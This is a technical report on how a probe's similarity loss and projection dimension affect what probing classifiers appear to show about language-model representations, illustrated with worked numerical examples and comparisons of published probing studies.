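# How the dimension and similarity loss of a probe change what it seems to show about a representation

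## What a probe measures and which decisions go into it

A probe is a small model that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out what those vectors encode. The network stays fixed during this training. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs from a language model's vectors alone, researchers tend to conclude that the language model has learned something about grammar. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first studies of this kind in language research to around 2015, and the method is now routine for language and vision models.

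A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the network, so a good score is less reliable evidence about the network than it may seem. The score depends heavily on the number of dimensions the probe works in and on its loss, the formula that defines an error during training. Changing either can reverse a ranking of models or hide a difference between them.

### Layers and representations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from other tokens through an operation called attention. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. The vector's length, written d, varies between models. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models ranging from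 7 layers with vectors of 256 numbers to 28 layers with vectors of 1,792.

In an encoder model such as BERT or RoBERTa, each token's representation can depend on every other token. In a causal model such as GPT-2, Llama or OPT, it can depend only on that token and the ones before it (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). Their training also differs, since encoder models learn to fill in hidden words and causal models learn to predict the next token. Weller and colleagues built pairs of models that differ only in these two respects. On MNLI, a benchmark of inference between sentences, their encoder with 400 million parameters scored higher than a causal model with 1 billion, even after they had trained the causal model further to fill in hidden words. So a difference between the two kinds of model in a probing study may well be real, but it is hard to tell how much of it is.

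Studies of sentences usually need one vector per sentence, so researchers must choose how to pool the tokens. In a causal model, only the last token has access to the whole sentence. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, therefore used the last token's vector for causal models and averaged over all tokens for encoder models. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) does nearly the reverse, using one special token to represent the sentence in encoder models and an average over tokens in causal models. Both choices are defensible, but in both papers a comparison between encoder and causal models is also a comparison between two ways of pooling.

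### The procedure

A researcher freezes the network, runs a dataset through it and stores the vectors from one layer, each with a label. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these vectors, and the probe's score on the rest is the result.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives a typical recent example. The researchers inject one of nine sentences into a model's internal processing at an early layer, then train a probe to identify the sentence from the last token's vector at a later layer. The probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each of the nine sentences and picks the sentence with the highest sum. Random guessing would be right one time in nine. In their comparison of training stages, the researchers also keep all trials on the same passage in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe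 cannot succeed by recognising a passage from training.

Belinkov writes a probe's result as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), a function of the probe g, the network f, the network's training data D_O and the probe's training data D_P. His example score of 87.8 can't be judged high or low without a comparison.

Some probes reproduce a structure of similarities instead of predicting a label. They take pairs of sentences and learn a map that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Nikolaev and Padó used this type of probe, which needs a task that supplies judgements about pairs.

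One such task is semantic textual similarity (STS), in which people rate how close two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a rating of 5 with "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin", which have the same meaning even though most of their content words differ.

In natural language inference (NLI), the label is a category, and the order of the sentences matters. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these examples to instruct the people who wrote SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs described in *A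 large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Human judgements of these labels are a little noisy. Four more people judged about a tenth of the pairs, and the original label and the four new ones all agreed on only 58% of those, though 98% had a majority label.

### Distances, angles and projections

A probe that works on pairs needs a number for how alike two vectors are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points:

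‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction), and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

The choice of similarity function can change which vectors count as most similar, even before a probe is trained. For example, if a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), the Euclidean distance from a to b is 5 and from a to c is about 1.4, so c is closer to a. By cosine similarity, b is the better match, because a and b point in the same direction and have a cosine of 1, while a and c have a cosine of 0.96.

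A linear projection multiplies each vector by a matrix M with k rows and d columns, which turns d numbers into k. Let M be the single row (0.8, −0.6). It sends a to 0, b to 0 and c to 1.4. After the projection, b is nearest to a by distance as well, at distance zero, although the original vectors have not changed. A training procedure with a label that groups a and b together would search for this kind of M.

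The rank of M is the number of independent directions that the map preserves. In three dimensions, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give rank 2. They map both (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 9) to (2, 1), so whatever the third entry encoded is lost. The rows (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) also produce two numbers, but the second is always twice the first, so the rank is 1. The projection dimension k is therefore an upper limit on the rank, and training may produce a matrix with a lower rank.

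A probe that separates entailment from contradiction can be scored by accuracy. For graded ratings, a common choice is the Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and is 1 when they match. Suppose people rate three pairs 5, 3 and 0, which a researcher rescales to differences of 0, 0.4 and 1, and a probe places the pairs at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 7. Spearman is 1 because the order is right, although the last distance is far too large. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, is about 0.92. If the probe swapped the distances of the first two pairs, Spearman would drop to 0.5. Cer and colleagues scored STS systems with Pearson, while Nikolaev and Padó scored their probes with Spearman, so their figures are not directly comparable.

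AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits probes that give each item a score for belonging to a class. It equals the chance that a random member of the class scores higher than a random non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.1, the member scores higher in three of the four member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. With more than two classes, researchers can compute the AUC for each class against the rest and average the results.

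### Three questions behind one score

Belinkov lists terms that researchers have used for what a good probe score shows, such as quality, readability and extractability, and finds that researchers often leave them undefined. The terms can mean at least three things: that the information is present in the vectors, that it is easy to read out, or that it shapes the main geometry of the space, meaning the distances and directions that dominate before anyone has trained a map.

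The claim that information is present is the weakest of these, and any probe, however complex, can be used to establish it. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a small GPT model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes on the model's vectors could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one answer into the other, so the low accuracy for colour did not mean that the vectors lacked information about the board.

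A restricted probe, such as one that can only take weighted sums, measures how easily a quantity can be read out of a representation. A quantity can be easy to read out even if the network never learned it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this with two-dimensional positions fed through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the hidden layer had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the positions almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. Given enough random features, almost any smooth quantity becomes a weighted sum of them. A probe can also memorise its training labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random but consistent.

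A probe can read out a property perfectly even if that property has little effect on distances in the original space. Suppose four sentences have the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the second entry encodes the property of interest. The projection M = (0, 1) reads it out without error. Yet (10, 1) is at distance 2 from a sentence that differs in the property and at distance 20 from one that shares it. The property accounts for only about 1% of the vectors' total variance, so distances before projection mostly reflect the first entry.

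Real networks show milder versions of this. Kutluozen and colleagues showed drawings of people and animals to DINOv3, a family of vision models, and trained linear probes to recover twelve position coordinates. In the middle-sized model they tested, the probe's predictions accounted for 0.88 of the variation in the coordinates. When they ran the regression in the other direction, the coordinates accounted for only 0.18 of the variance in the model's vectors. Any twelve numbers can account for only part of that variance, so the share is less small than it seems. In one of the two drawing styles, the maximum was 0.61 and the coordinates accounted for 0.21. The two measures also rank the smallest and largest DINOv3 models in the study differently, though neither measure is wrong. From the smallest to the largest, the probe's score rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance fell from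 0.257 to 0.169.

Language models can show the same split. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of identifying which of 30 personas a dialogue with a Llama model involved. A linear probe reaches an AUC of 0.972, while unprojected cosine similarity reaches 0.771 on the same vectors.

The share of variance a feature explains does not measure its importance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify inputs by a simple feature and, separately, by a complicated one. The network classified unseen inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one around 5%.

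Probe results also don't show whether the network uses the information. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property from the vectors. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to alter the vectors and observe the output. Lee and colleagues treat claims about use as a different kind of claim with its own test.

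### The decisions, in order

Someone who sets up a probing study of sentences has to settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. **Task.** Which property to look for, and which dataset stands in for it. The Othello probes went from failure to near-perfection on this decision alone.
2. **Pooling.** How to get from many token vectors to one, at each layer under study.
3. **Similarity function.** Euclidean distance, cosine or something else.
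4. **Loss.** What counts as an error in training. A loss can demand that distances match the human ratings, or merely that a premise lie closer to its entailment than to its contradiction.
5. **Dimension.** How many rows M has.
6. **Training.** How long to train, when to stop, how hard to penalise large weights. For Kutluozen and colleagues, tuning that penalty instead of fixing it in advance doubled the probe's score on an untrained DINOv3 network, from 0.33 to 0.66.
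7. **Score.** Accuracy, Spearman, AUC or another summary, on held-out data.

Nikolaev and Padó acknowledge that their results depend on a long series of such choices and that other choices might lead to somewhat different conclusions. This report focuses on loss and dimension, and discusses the other choices where they affect these two. It treats the two together because of a puzzling result in Nikolaev and Padó's study. On SNLI and MNLI, their models reached their best accuracy with 128 or more dimensions under one loss, but gained nothing beyond 16 under another.

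## Choosing the similarity loss

Nikolaev and Padó used three losses, one for STS and two for NLI. All three train a matrix M that multiplies every sentence vector. They differ in what counts as an error, and that difference is enough to change which model performs best.

### The three losses

For STS, the label l is a difference in meaning between 0 and 1. The researchers reversed and rescaled the human ratings, so that a rating of 5 becomes 0 and a rating of 0 becomes 1. For two sentences with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the distance-regression loss is

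L = (‖Mxᵢ − Mxⱼ‖ − l)²

The loss is zero only when the projected distance equals the label.

For NLI, they left out the neutral pairs. The triplet loss takes a premise p, one hypothesis e that follows from it and one hypothesis c that contradicts it. If q = ‖Mp − Me‖ is the distance from premise to entailment and r = ‖Mp − Mc‖ is the distance from premise to contradiction, the loss is

L = max(0, q − r)

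This is zero whenever the entailment is at least as close as the contradiction, however small the difference.

The cosine-pair loss takes one premise p and one hypothesis h at a time:

L = (1 − cos(Mp, Mh))² for an entailment

L = (−1 − cos(Mp, Mh))² for a contradiction

The loss is zero only if the projected vectors point in exactly the same direction for an entailment, or exactly opposite directions for a contradiction. The score is less strict. An entailment counts as correct if its cosine is above 0, and a contradiction if its cosine is 0 or below.

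| Loss | What it requires | Effect of multiplying M by 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance regression | A scale: every distance matches its label | Distances no longer match the labels | Spearman correlation |
| Triplet | An order within each premise | Errors grow tenfold, but the order stays the same | Share of triplets in the right order |
| Cosine-pair | A direction for each pair, with one threshold for all pairs | None | Share of pairs on the right side of 0 |

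In the STS setting, training can select a probe with a worse score, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher Spearman correlation. Suppose three pairs have the labels 0, 0.4 and 1. A probe that places them at distances 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect Spearman correlation and an average loss of 2.52. Another probe places them at distances 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. Its average loss is only 0.06, but it puts the first two pairs in the wrong order, so its Spearman correlation is 0.5.

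The triplet loss is weak in a different way, because a map can minimise it by discarding everything. If every entry of M is zero, all projected vectors coincide, so q and r are both 0 and the loss is 0. Halving M also halves the loss without changing the order of any triplet, so a falling triplet loss does not show that a probe is getting better at ordering sentences.

The zero map's accuracy depends on how the test counts ties. *LAMB* (2026), which introduces a language model for Latin, counts a tie as an error in its triplet test, so a map that sends everything to one point would score 0%, rather than the 100% it would score if ties counted as correct. *LAMB* also reports the mean margin, which is the average difference between the anchor's cosine with the right item and its cosine with the wrong one. This distinguishes a model that orders triplets clearly from one that barely gets them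 right. Collapse is unlikely to have affected Nikolaev and Padó's results much, because they kept the version of each NLI probe that performed best on a separate development set.

Many triplet losses avoid the problem by adding a margin m. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026), a study of matching records that refer to the same entity, uses

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

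where a is the anchor, p the matching record, n the non-matching one and d a distance based on cosine. A tie now costs m instead of nothing. With Euclidean distance, a margin is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a probe that orders all its training triplets correctly can satisfy any margin by multiplying M by a large enough number. Cosines do not change when M grows, so a probe can't meet a cosine margin that way.

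A reversed sign in Nikolaev and Padó's paper could also mislead anyone who reimplements their triplet probe. The paper gives the condition for a correct triplet as r − q < 0, which means that the contradiction is closer to the premise than the entailment is, but the loss trains the probe to do the opposite. This is almost certainly a misprint for q − r < 0, since the paper reports triplet accuracies above 0.9.

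### How the two NLI scores can reverse a ranking

Consider four premises, each with one entailment and one contradiction, and two models whose probes produce these cosines with the premise:

| Premise | X: entailment | X: contradiction | Y: entailment | Y: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

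Model X orders all four premises correctly, so its triplet accuracy is 100%. But three of its contradictions have positive cosines, which count as errors in the pair score, so its pair accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%. Model Y orders only the first three premises correctly, so its triplet accuracy is 75%. Its only pair error is the contradiction at 0.5, so its pair accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. The two scores rank the models in opposite orders, even though both use the same eight cosines for each model.

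Here, each training loss ranks X and Y in the same order as its corresponding score. The average cosine-pair loss is lower for Y (0.56, compared with 0.81 for X), while a triplet loss computed on cosines is lower for X (0, compared with 0.025 for Y).

X's low pair accuracy comes entirely from the position of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.55 instead of 0, X would classify all eight pairs correctly, while no threshold gets Y above 7/8. A researcher who sees high triplet accuracy and low pair accuracy can therefore fit the threshold on development data and measure how much the gap shrinks. The gap will not always disappear, because a single threshold has to work for every premise. If one premise had a cosine of 0.9 with its entailment and 0.5 with its contradiction, and another had 0.3 and 0.1, both would be in the right order, but no single threshold would separate the entailments from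 the contradictions.

The two accuracies can't differ by an arbitrary amount, however. Let T be the triplet accuracy and P the pair accuracy over n premises, each with one entailment and one contradiction. For both pairs of a premise to be correct, the entailment's cosine must be above 0 and the contradiction's must be 0 or below. The entailment then has the higher cosine, so the triplet is correct too. It follows that a premise with a wrong triplet has at most one correct pair, while a premise with a correct triplet has at most two. The number of correct pairs is therefore at most

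2Tn + (1 − T)n = (1 + T)n

There are 2n pairs, so

P ≤ (1 + T)/2

Model Y sits exactly on this bound, since (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875.

Triplet accuracy T also sets a lower bound on pair accuracy P. If both pairs of a premise are wrong, the entailment's cosine is 0 or below and the contradiction's is above 0, so the triplet is wrong too. Every correct triplet therefore has at least one correct pair, and P ≥ T/2. A triplet accuracy of 90% is compatible with any pair accuracy from 45% to 95%, so the model with the higher triplet accuracy can easily have the lower pair accuracy. A pair accuracy of 90%, however, guarantees a triplet accuracy of at least 80%.

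Both bounds hold only when the two scores use the same items and the same cosines. Nikolaev and Padó trained separate probes for the two settings and used Euclidean distance for triplets, so the bounds do not apply directly to their figures.

### Why targets of +1 and −1 may favour few dimensions

The cosine-pair loss may also help explain why Nikolaev and Padó's pair probes stopped improving at 16 dimensions but their triplet probes did not. The argument below is a deduction from the formula, and the paper did not test it.

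With k = 1, each projected sentence is a single number. The cosine between two non-zero numbers is +1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have different signs. The cosine therefore equals the target on every pair the probe classifies correctly.

Cosines near +1 or −1 are harder to reach in more dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in k dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√k, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions, about 0.09 for 128 and about 0.04 for 512. Sentence vectors are not random, and training changes M, but these figures illustrate how unusual a cosine near ±1 is in a large space. The loss for a premise can reach zero only if the probe places the premise, its entailment and its contradiction on a single line through the origin. Features that pull the three sentences off that line add to the loss, even when they help distinguish an entailment from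 a contradiction.

The triplet loss only requires the entailment to be slightly closer to the anchor than the negative example is, so the probe can add up small pieces of evidence from many directions.

However, a one-dimensional probe has a loss of 4 for every pair it gets wrong, because its cosines are always +1 or −1. If its accuracy is A, its average loss is 4(1 − A). A probe whose cosines were all 0 would have an average loss of 1, so the one-dimensional probe does better only when its accuracy is above 75%. If the available information makes entailment 70% likely for some kind of pair, the loss is lowest at a cosine of 0.4, where it averages 0.84, compared with 1.2 at a cosine of +1. A probe needs at least two dimensions to produce intermediate cosines like this. The loss may therefore favour a small number of dimensions over a large number without favouring a single dimension.

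The argument also does not imply that the best possible training loss rises with k. A probe with 128 rows can reproduce any probe with 16 rows by setting the remaining rows to zero. If the targets do matter, they must affect which probe training finds in practice or how well that probe generalizes to new sentences.

One could test the explanation by keeping the cosines and the pairs but removing the extreme targets. The loss could be max(0, −cos) for entailments and max(0, cos) for contradictions, which is zero whenever a pair is on the right side of the threshold. If probes then improved beyond 16 dimensions, the targets would be a likely cause of the earlier plateau. If they still stopped improving at 16, the cosine itself, the common threshold or the data would be a more likely cause.

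### What else changes between triplets and pairs

Nikolaev and Padó's two NLI settings differ in several ways besides their targets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the targets.

Vector length affects Euclidean distance but not cosine similarity, so the two measures can disagree. Suppose the projected premise is (1, 0), its entailment is (4, 0) and its contradiction is (0, 1). The entailment has a cosine of 1 with the premise and the contradiction has a cosine of 0, so both pairs are correct. By Euclidean distance, the entailment is 3 away from the premise and the contradiction only about 1.4, so the triplet is wrong. Pair accuracy P is then 1 and triplet accuracy T is 0, which breaks the bound P ≤ (1 + T)/2 because the two scores use different measures of similarity.

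Cosine similarity also depends on the position of the origin. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves all distances unchanged, since it cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, but it can change cosines drastically. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but after adding (0, 10) to both, their cosine is 0.98. If a model's sentence vectors share a large common component, a cosine probe has to remove it before any contradiction can get a negative cosine, while a distance probe doesn't need to. Nikolaev and Padó's projections have no bias term (a constant vector added after the multiplication), so M alone has to remove the common component.

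The two settings also cover different data. A triplet needs a premise that has both an entailment and a contradiction, while the pair setting can use any premise with either. For SNLI, the test set has 3,247 triplets or 6,781 pairs, which is roughly the same material. For ANLI, a dataset built to be hard for language models, the test set has 2,132 pairs but only 117 triplets. Each triplet therefore changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, and Nikolaev and Padó describe the ANLI triplet results as unstable. The ANLI training set has more triplets than pairs, 217,940 against 94,076, because one premise can appear in many triplets. A premise with three entailments and three contradictions makes six pairs but nine triplets. Premises with many hypotheses therefore have more influence on a triplet probe than on a pair probe.

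For MNLI, the paper lists the same sizes for both settings, with 6,703 test items in each. If one figure counts triplets and the other counts pairs, they are unlikely to match by chance, so one of them may be a copying error.

Finally, the decision rule changes from a comparison within one premise to a fixed threshold. Both rules use a symmetric measure, distance or cosine, for entailment, which is asymmetric, so a probe that uses one M for both sentences gives the same number whichever of them is the premise. Nikolaev and Padó acknowledge this limitation for cosine and note that cosine works well in practice.

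For a cleaner comparison, a researcher could train one probe with a triplet loss on cosines and another with the cosine-pair loss, using the same premises and hypotheses, and then compute both accuracies for each probe. The four accuracies would show how much of a difference comes from the training loss and how much from the score.

Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, comes closer to this for images. The study's contrastive loss works on pairs, like the cosine-pair loss. It pulls two images of the same class towards distance 0 and pushes images of different classes apart until their distance reaches a margin of 1. The triplet loss uses the same margin, but requires only that an image be closer to its own class than to another by at least 1.

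The two losses produced different geometries from the same data. On artificial data, the average spread within a class was 0.074 with the triplet loss and 0.031 with the contrastive loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the spreads were 0.0059 and 0.0030 respectively. Zeng also found that 65% of training examples still had a non-zero loss late in training with the contrastive loss, compared with 38% with the triplet loss. This is because the contrastive formula keeps adding to the loss until two images of the same digit coincide, even if they are already much closer to each other than to any other digit. The cosine-pair loss has the same property, because an entailment with a cosine of 0.4 already counts as correct but still has a loss of 0.36.

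The triplet loss gave better classification accuracy than the contrastive loss in Zeng's experiments, with 93.7% against 90.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It also did better at retrieval on the same set when only the nearest image counted, with 91.9% against 84.3%. When a correct image anywhere among the nearest ten was enough, the contrastive loss did better, with 99.0% against 97.9%. Which loss did better at retrieval therefore depended on how many neighbours the score allowed. Zeng trained neural networks and not just linear maps, so the size of these differences is weak evidence about probes on frozen vectors.

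### Each loss tends to win on its own score

The clearest evidence about probes comes from research on grammar. A dependency tree links the words of a sentence by their grammatical relations, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them in the tree. The existing structural probe learns a projection matrix M that makes the distances between word vectors match these syntactic distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared this probe with a simple parser, a program that predicts the tree. The parser used the same distance function and kind of matrix, but a different loss.

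The structural probe's loss adds up the errors in all pairwise distances. The parser's loss is

L = (total length of the links in the correct tree) − (total length of the shortest tree that connects all the words)

with both lengths measured by the current projected distances. It is zero when the correct tree is the shortest one. Words that are not linked in the tree can be at any distance from each other, provided that no shorter tree results.

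The researchers trained both the parser and the structural probe on the final layer of multilingual BERT, for nine languages. They scored each method on UUAS, the percentage of links in the tree that it recovers, and DSpr, the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine.

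This can happen even in a small example. Take a sentence of four words linked in a chain, where the true distance between two words is the number of links between them. Suppose a parser places linked words at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance 5. The shortest tree is then the correct one, so the parser's UUAS is 100%. Its DSpr is only 0.95, because it does not distinguish a distance of 2 from a distance of 3. For a chain of ten words, the same scheme still gives a UUAS of 100%, but the DSpr falls to 0.70. This fits Hall Maudslay and colleagues' guess that their parser's DSpr was especially low for Japanese and Arabic because the sentences in those languages were longer on average in their data.

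To check how much of the gap reflected a difference in the trees, they converted each method's distances into a tree, computed new distances by counting links in that tree, and calculated the correlation again. The average difference between the methods shrank to 0.0006, now in the parser's favour. The parser's trees gave distances about as good as those from the probe's trees, so most of the structural probe's advantage on DSpr had come from the form of the parser's output.

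One reviewer objected that a loss built around trees makes it impossible to test whether a probe discovers trees by itself. The researchers replied that the structural probe also learns from trees, in the form of tables of distances. This is mathematically correct, since a tree and its complete table of distances determine each other.

 

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers tuned the rank of the matrix along with the learning rate, so the two methods may have used different ranks. The comparison still shows that two targets containing the same information can lead to different rankings when the losses penalise different errors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, partly because researchers already understand it well, and argue that anyone proposing a new score should show why it is worthwhile.

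White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, changed the distance function instead. They kept the loss and the number of parameters, but passed the projected distance through a kernel, a function that stands in for a comparison in a transformed space. With u = ‖Mxᵢ − Mxⱼ‖, their most successful version, the radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, gives

d = √(2 − 2·exp(−u² / 2σ²))

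where σ sets how quickly the curve flattens. For small u, d grows roughly in proportion to u. For large u, it levels off at √2, or about 1.41, so the probe can't reproduce a syntactic distance of 3 or 4. Distant words also have little influence on training, because moving them barely changes d.

The results follow the same pattern as the parser's. The RBF probe had the best UUAS in all six languages tested, rising from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. It had the best DSpr in only two languages. In English, its DSpr was 0.721, compared with 0.738 for the ordinary linear probe. White and colleagues suggest that the levelling-off partly explains this.

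They also conclude that BERT encodes some syntactic information non-linearly, but the RBF result does not support this. The RBF distance always rises when u rises, so it puts pairs of words in the same order as u does. UUAS and DSpr depend only on that order, so a linear probe with the matrix that the RBF probe learned would get exactly the same scores. The kernel in effect changed the loss, which helped training find a better linear map. The penalties that the researchers added for large or high-rank matrices may also have helped.

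A score can also favour one method over another even when both are fitted with the same loss. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between the sentence vectors of language models that had each learned a single language, using about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair. A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect the space, so it preserves all lengths and angles. An affine map can also stretch, squash and shift it. Both minimise the squared error between the mapped vector and the translation's vector.

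Over 36 language pairs, the results at the final layer were:

| Map | Correct translation is nearest by cosine | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.439 |

For all 36 pairs, Procrustes maps gave better retrieval and affine maps gave lower squared error. The lower squared error is unsurprising, since every rotation is also an affine map. Zhou and colleagues suggest that affine maps reduce squared error by stretching some directions more than others, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on.

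Squared error and cosine similarity can conflict. Suppose the right translation has the vector (1, 0) and a wrong one has (0.8, 0.6). A mapped vector of (2, 0) has a squared error of 1, but its cosine with the right translation is also 1, the highest possible. A mapped vector of (0.85, 0.35) has a squared error of 0.145, but its cosine is higher with the wrong translation (0.97) than with the right one (0.92).

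Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on either score. They took an English model's vector for one country, mapped it, and inserted it into another model that was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. With Procrustes maps, the inserted country's capital became more likely in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. Affine maps tended to make both capitals more likely, often with a larger increase for the original country's capital. Retrieval was therefore the better guide to whether the second model could use the mapped vector.

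### Matching the loss to the claim

If the loss favours its own score, one remedy is to choose the score first and train for it. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, did this with models that process recorded speech. Their probe maps the vector of a spoken sentence into the space of a text model, and the score is how often the nearest text by cosine is the right one. For a spoken sentence with projected vector z and candidate texts with vectors yⱼ, the loss is

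L = −log [ exp(20·cos(z, y_right)) / Σⱼ exp(20·cos(z, yⱼ)) ]

The sum runs over all the training texts. The loss is close to 0 only if the right text has a clearly higher cosine than every other candidate, which is what the score measures. A lead of 0.1 over a competitor makes the right text's term about 7.4 times as large as the competitor's. Adding 0.3 to all the cosines would not change the loss, so the probe doesn't need a common threshold or cosines near +1 and −1.

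A matched loss makes a low score easier to interpret, because the probe was trained for what the score measures. The score must still suit the claim. Retrieval supports the claim that a linear map can pick out the right sentence from a set of candidates. Showing that distances reflect degrees of similarity requires graded labels, and showing that the vectors of contradictory sentences point in opposite directions requires testing the sign of the cosine.

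A loss can also do badly because training failed. *Studies on Sign Language Retrieval in Low-Resource Dictionary Settings* (2026) compares several losses for models that place video clips of signs in ordinary or hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room towards its edge. One loss, which compares each clip with a learned point for its class, failed for two of the hyperbolic models. The worse of the two did not fit its training data, so the researchers attribute the result to optimisation rather than to the geometry of the space. Similarly, if any probe's training error is high, a low test score may reflect the training procedure more than the representation.

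## Choosing the number of dimensions

The dimension at which a probe stops improving, such as 16 for Nikolaev and Padó's cosine-pair probes, depends partly on what the probe has to reproduce, how it is trained and how the researcher decides that improvement has stopped. It is therefore not simply the amount of space a model uses for a property.

### What k limits

The squared distance between two projected vectors is

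‖Mx − My‖² = (x − y)ᵀ MᵀM (x − y)

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The distances therefore depend on M only through MᵀM, a matrix with d rows and d columns that defines the learned metric. Its rank, like that of M, is at most k.

A small k also means fewer parameters. For vectors of d = 1,024 numbers, a projection to k = 64 dimensions has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 entries, a sixteenth of the 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 in a square matrix. These counts exaggerate the difference in freedom, because rotating all the projected vectors leaves every distance the same, so many matrices M give the same metric. The number of independent parameters is dk − k(k − 1)/2, which is 63,520 for k = 64 and 524,800 for k = 1,024, so the smaller probe has about an eighth as many as the larger one.

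Lowering k restricts the probe to fewer directions and also leaves it less capacity to memorise its training data. With a small training set, the second effect may be larger. Repeating the experiment with half the data gives some indication of whether memorisation matters, because if it does, the k with the best score should change.

### Reading a plateau as a size

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each of several values of the dimension k, often powers of two, and plot the held-out score against k. The score typically rises and then levels off, although it can also fall again. Many researchers take the smallest k on the plateau as the size of the subspace that encodes the property.

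If a probe with 64 dimensions scores as well as one with 1,024, 64 directions are enough for that task and that score. It is harder to show that the property needs 64. A lower score at 32 could mean that no good 32-dimensional probe exists, or that training failed to find one. Even if 32 dimensions are too few, the minimum could be anywhere from 33 to 64 if the sweep tests nothing in between.

Even a correct minimum number of dimensions doesn't show that the property is confined to those directions, because another set of directions may carry the same information. It also doesn't show how much of the representation's variance the property accounts for.

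This interpretation also depends on the plateau coming from the network, but the target often has a minimum dimension of its own, which would be the same for any network.

### The dimension of the target

The structural probe's targets are the distances between words in a dependency tree. If the probe matches them with squared distances, an exact solution exists for every tree. One solution places any one word at the origin and gives each link its own axis. Every other word has a 1 on the axes of the links between it and the word at the origin, and 0 elsewhere. Two words then differ on exactly the axes of the links between them, and each of these adds 1 to the squared distance. A tree of n words has n − 1 links, so n − 1 dimensions are enough.

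A probe needs at least n − 1 dimensions for its squared distances to match the tree distances in an n-word sentence exactly. If three words form a chain in the tree, their squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, so by Pythagoras's theorem the two links are at right angles. The same kind of calculation gives a right angle between any two links in the tree, even if they share no word. The n − 1 links therefore point in n − 1 perpendicular directions, so a sentence of 50 words needs 49 dimensions.

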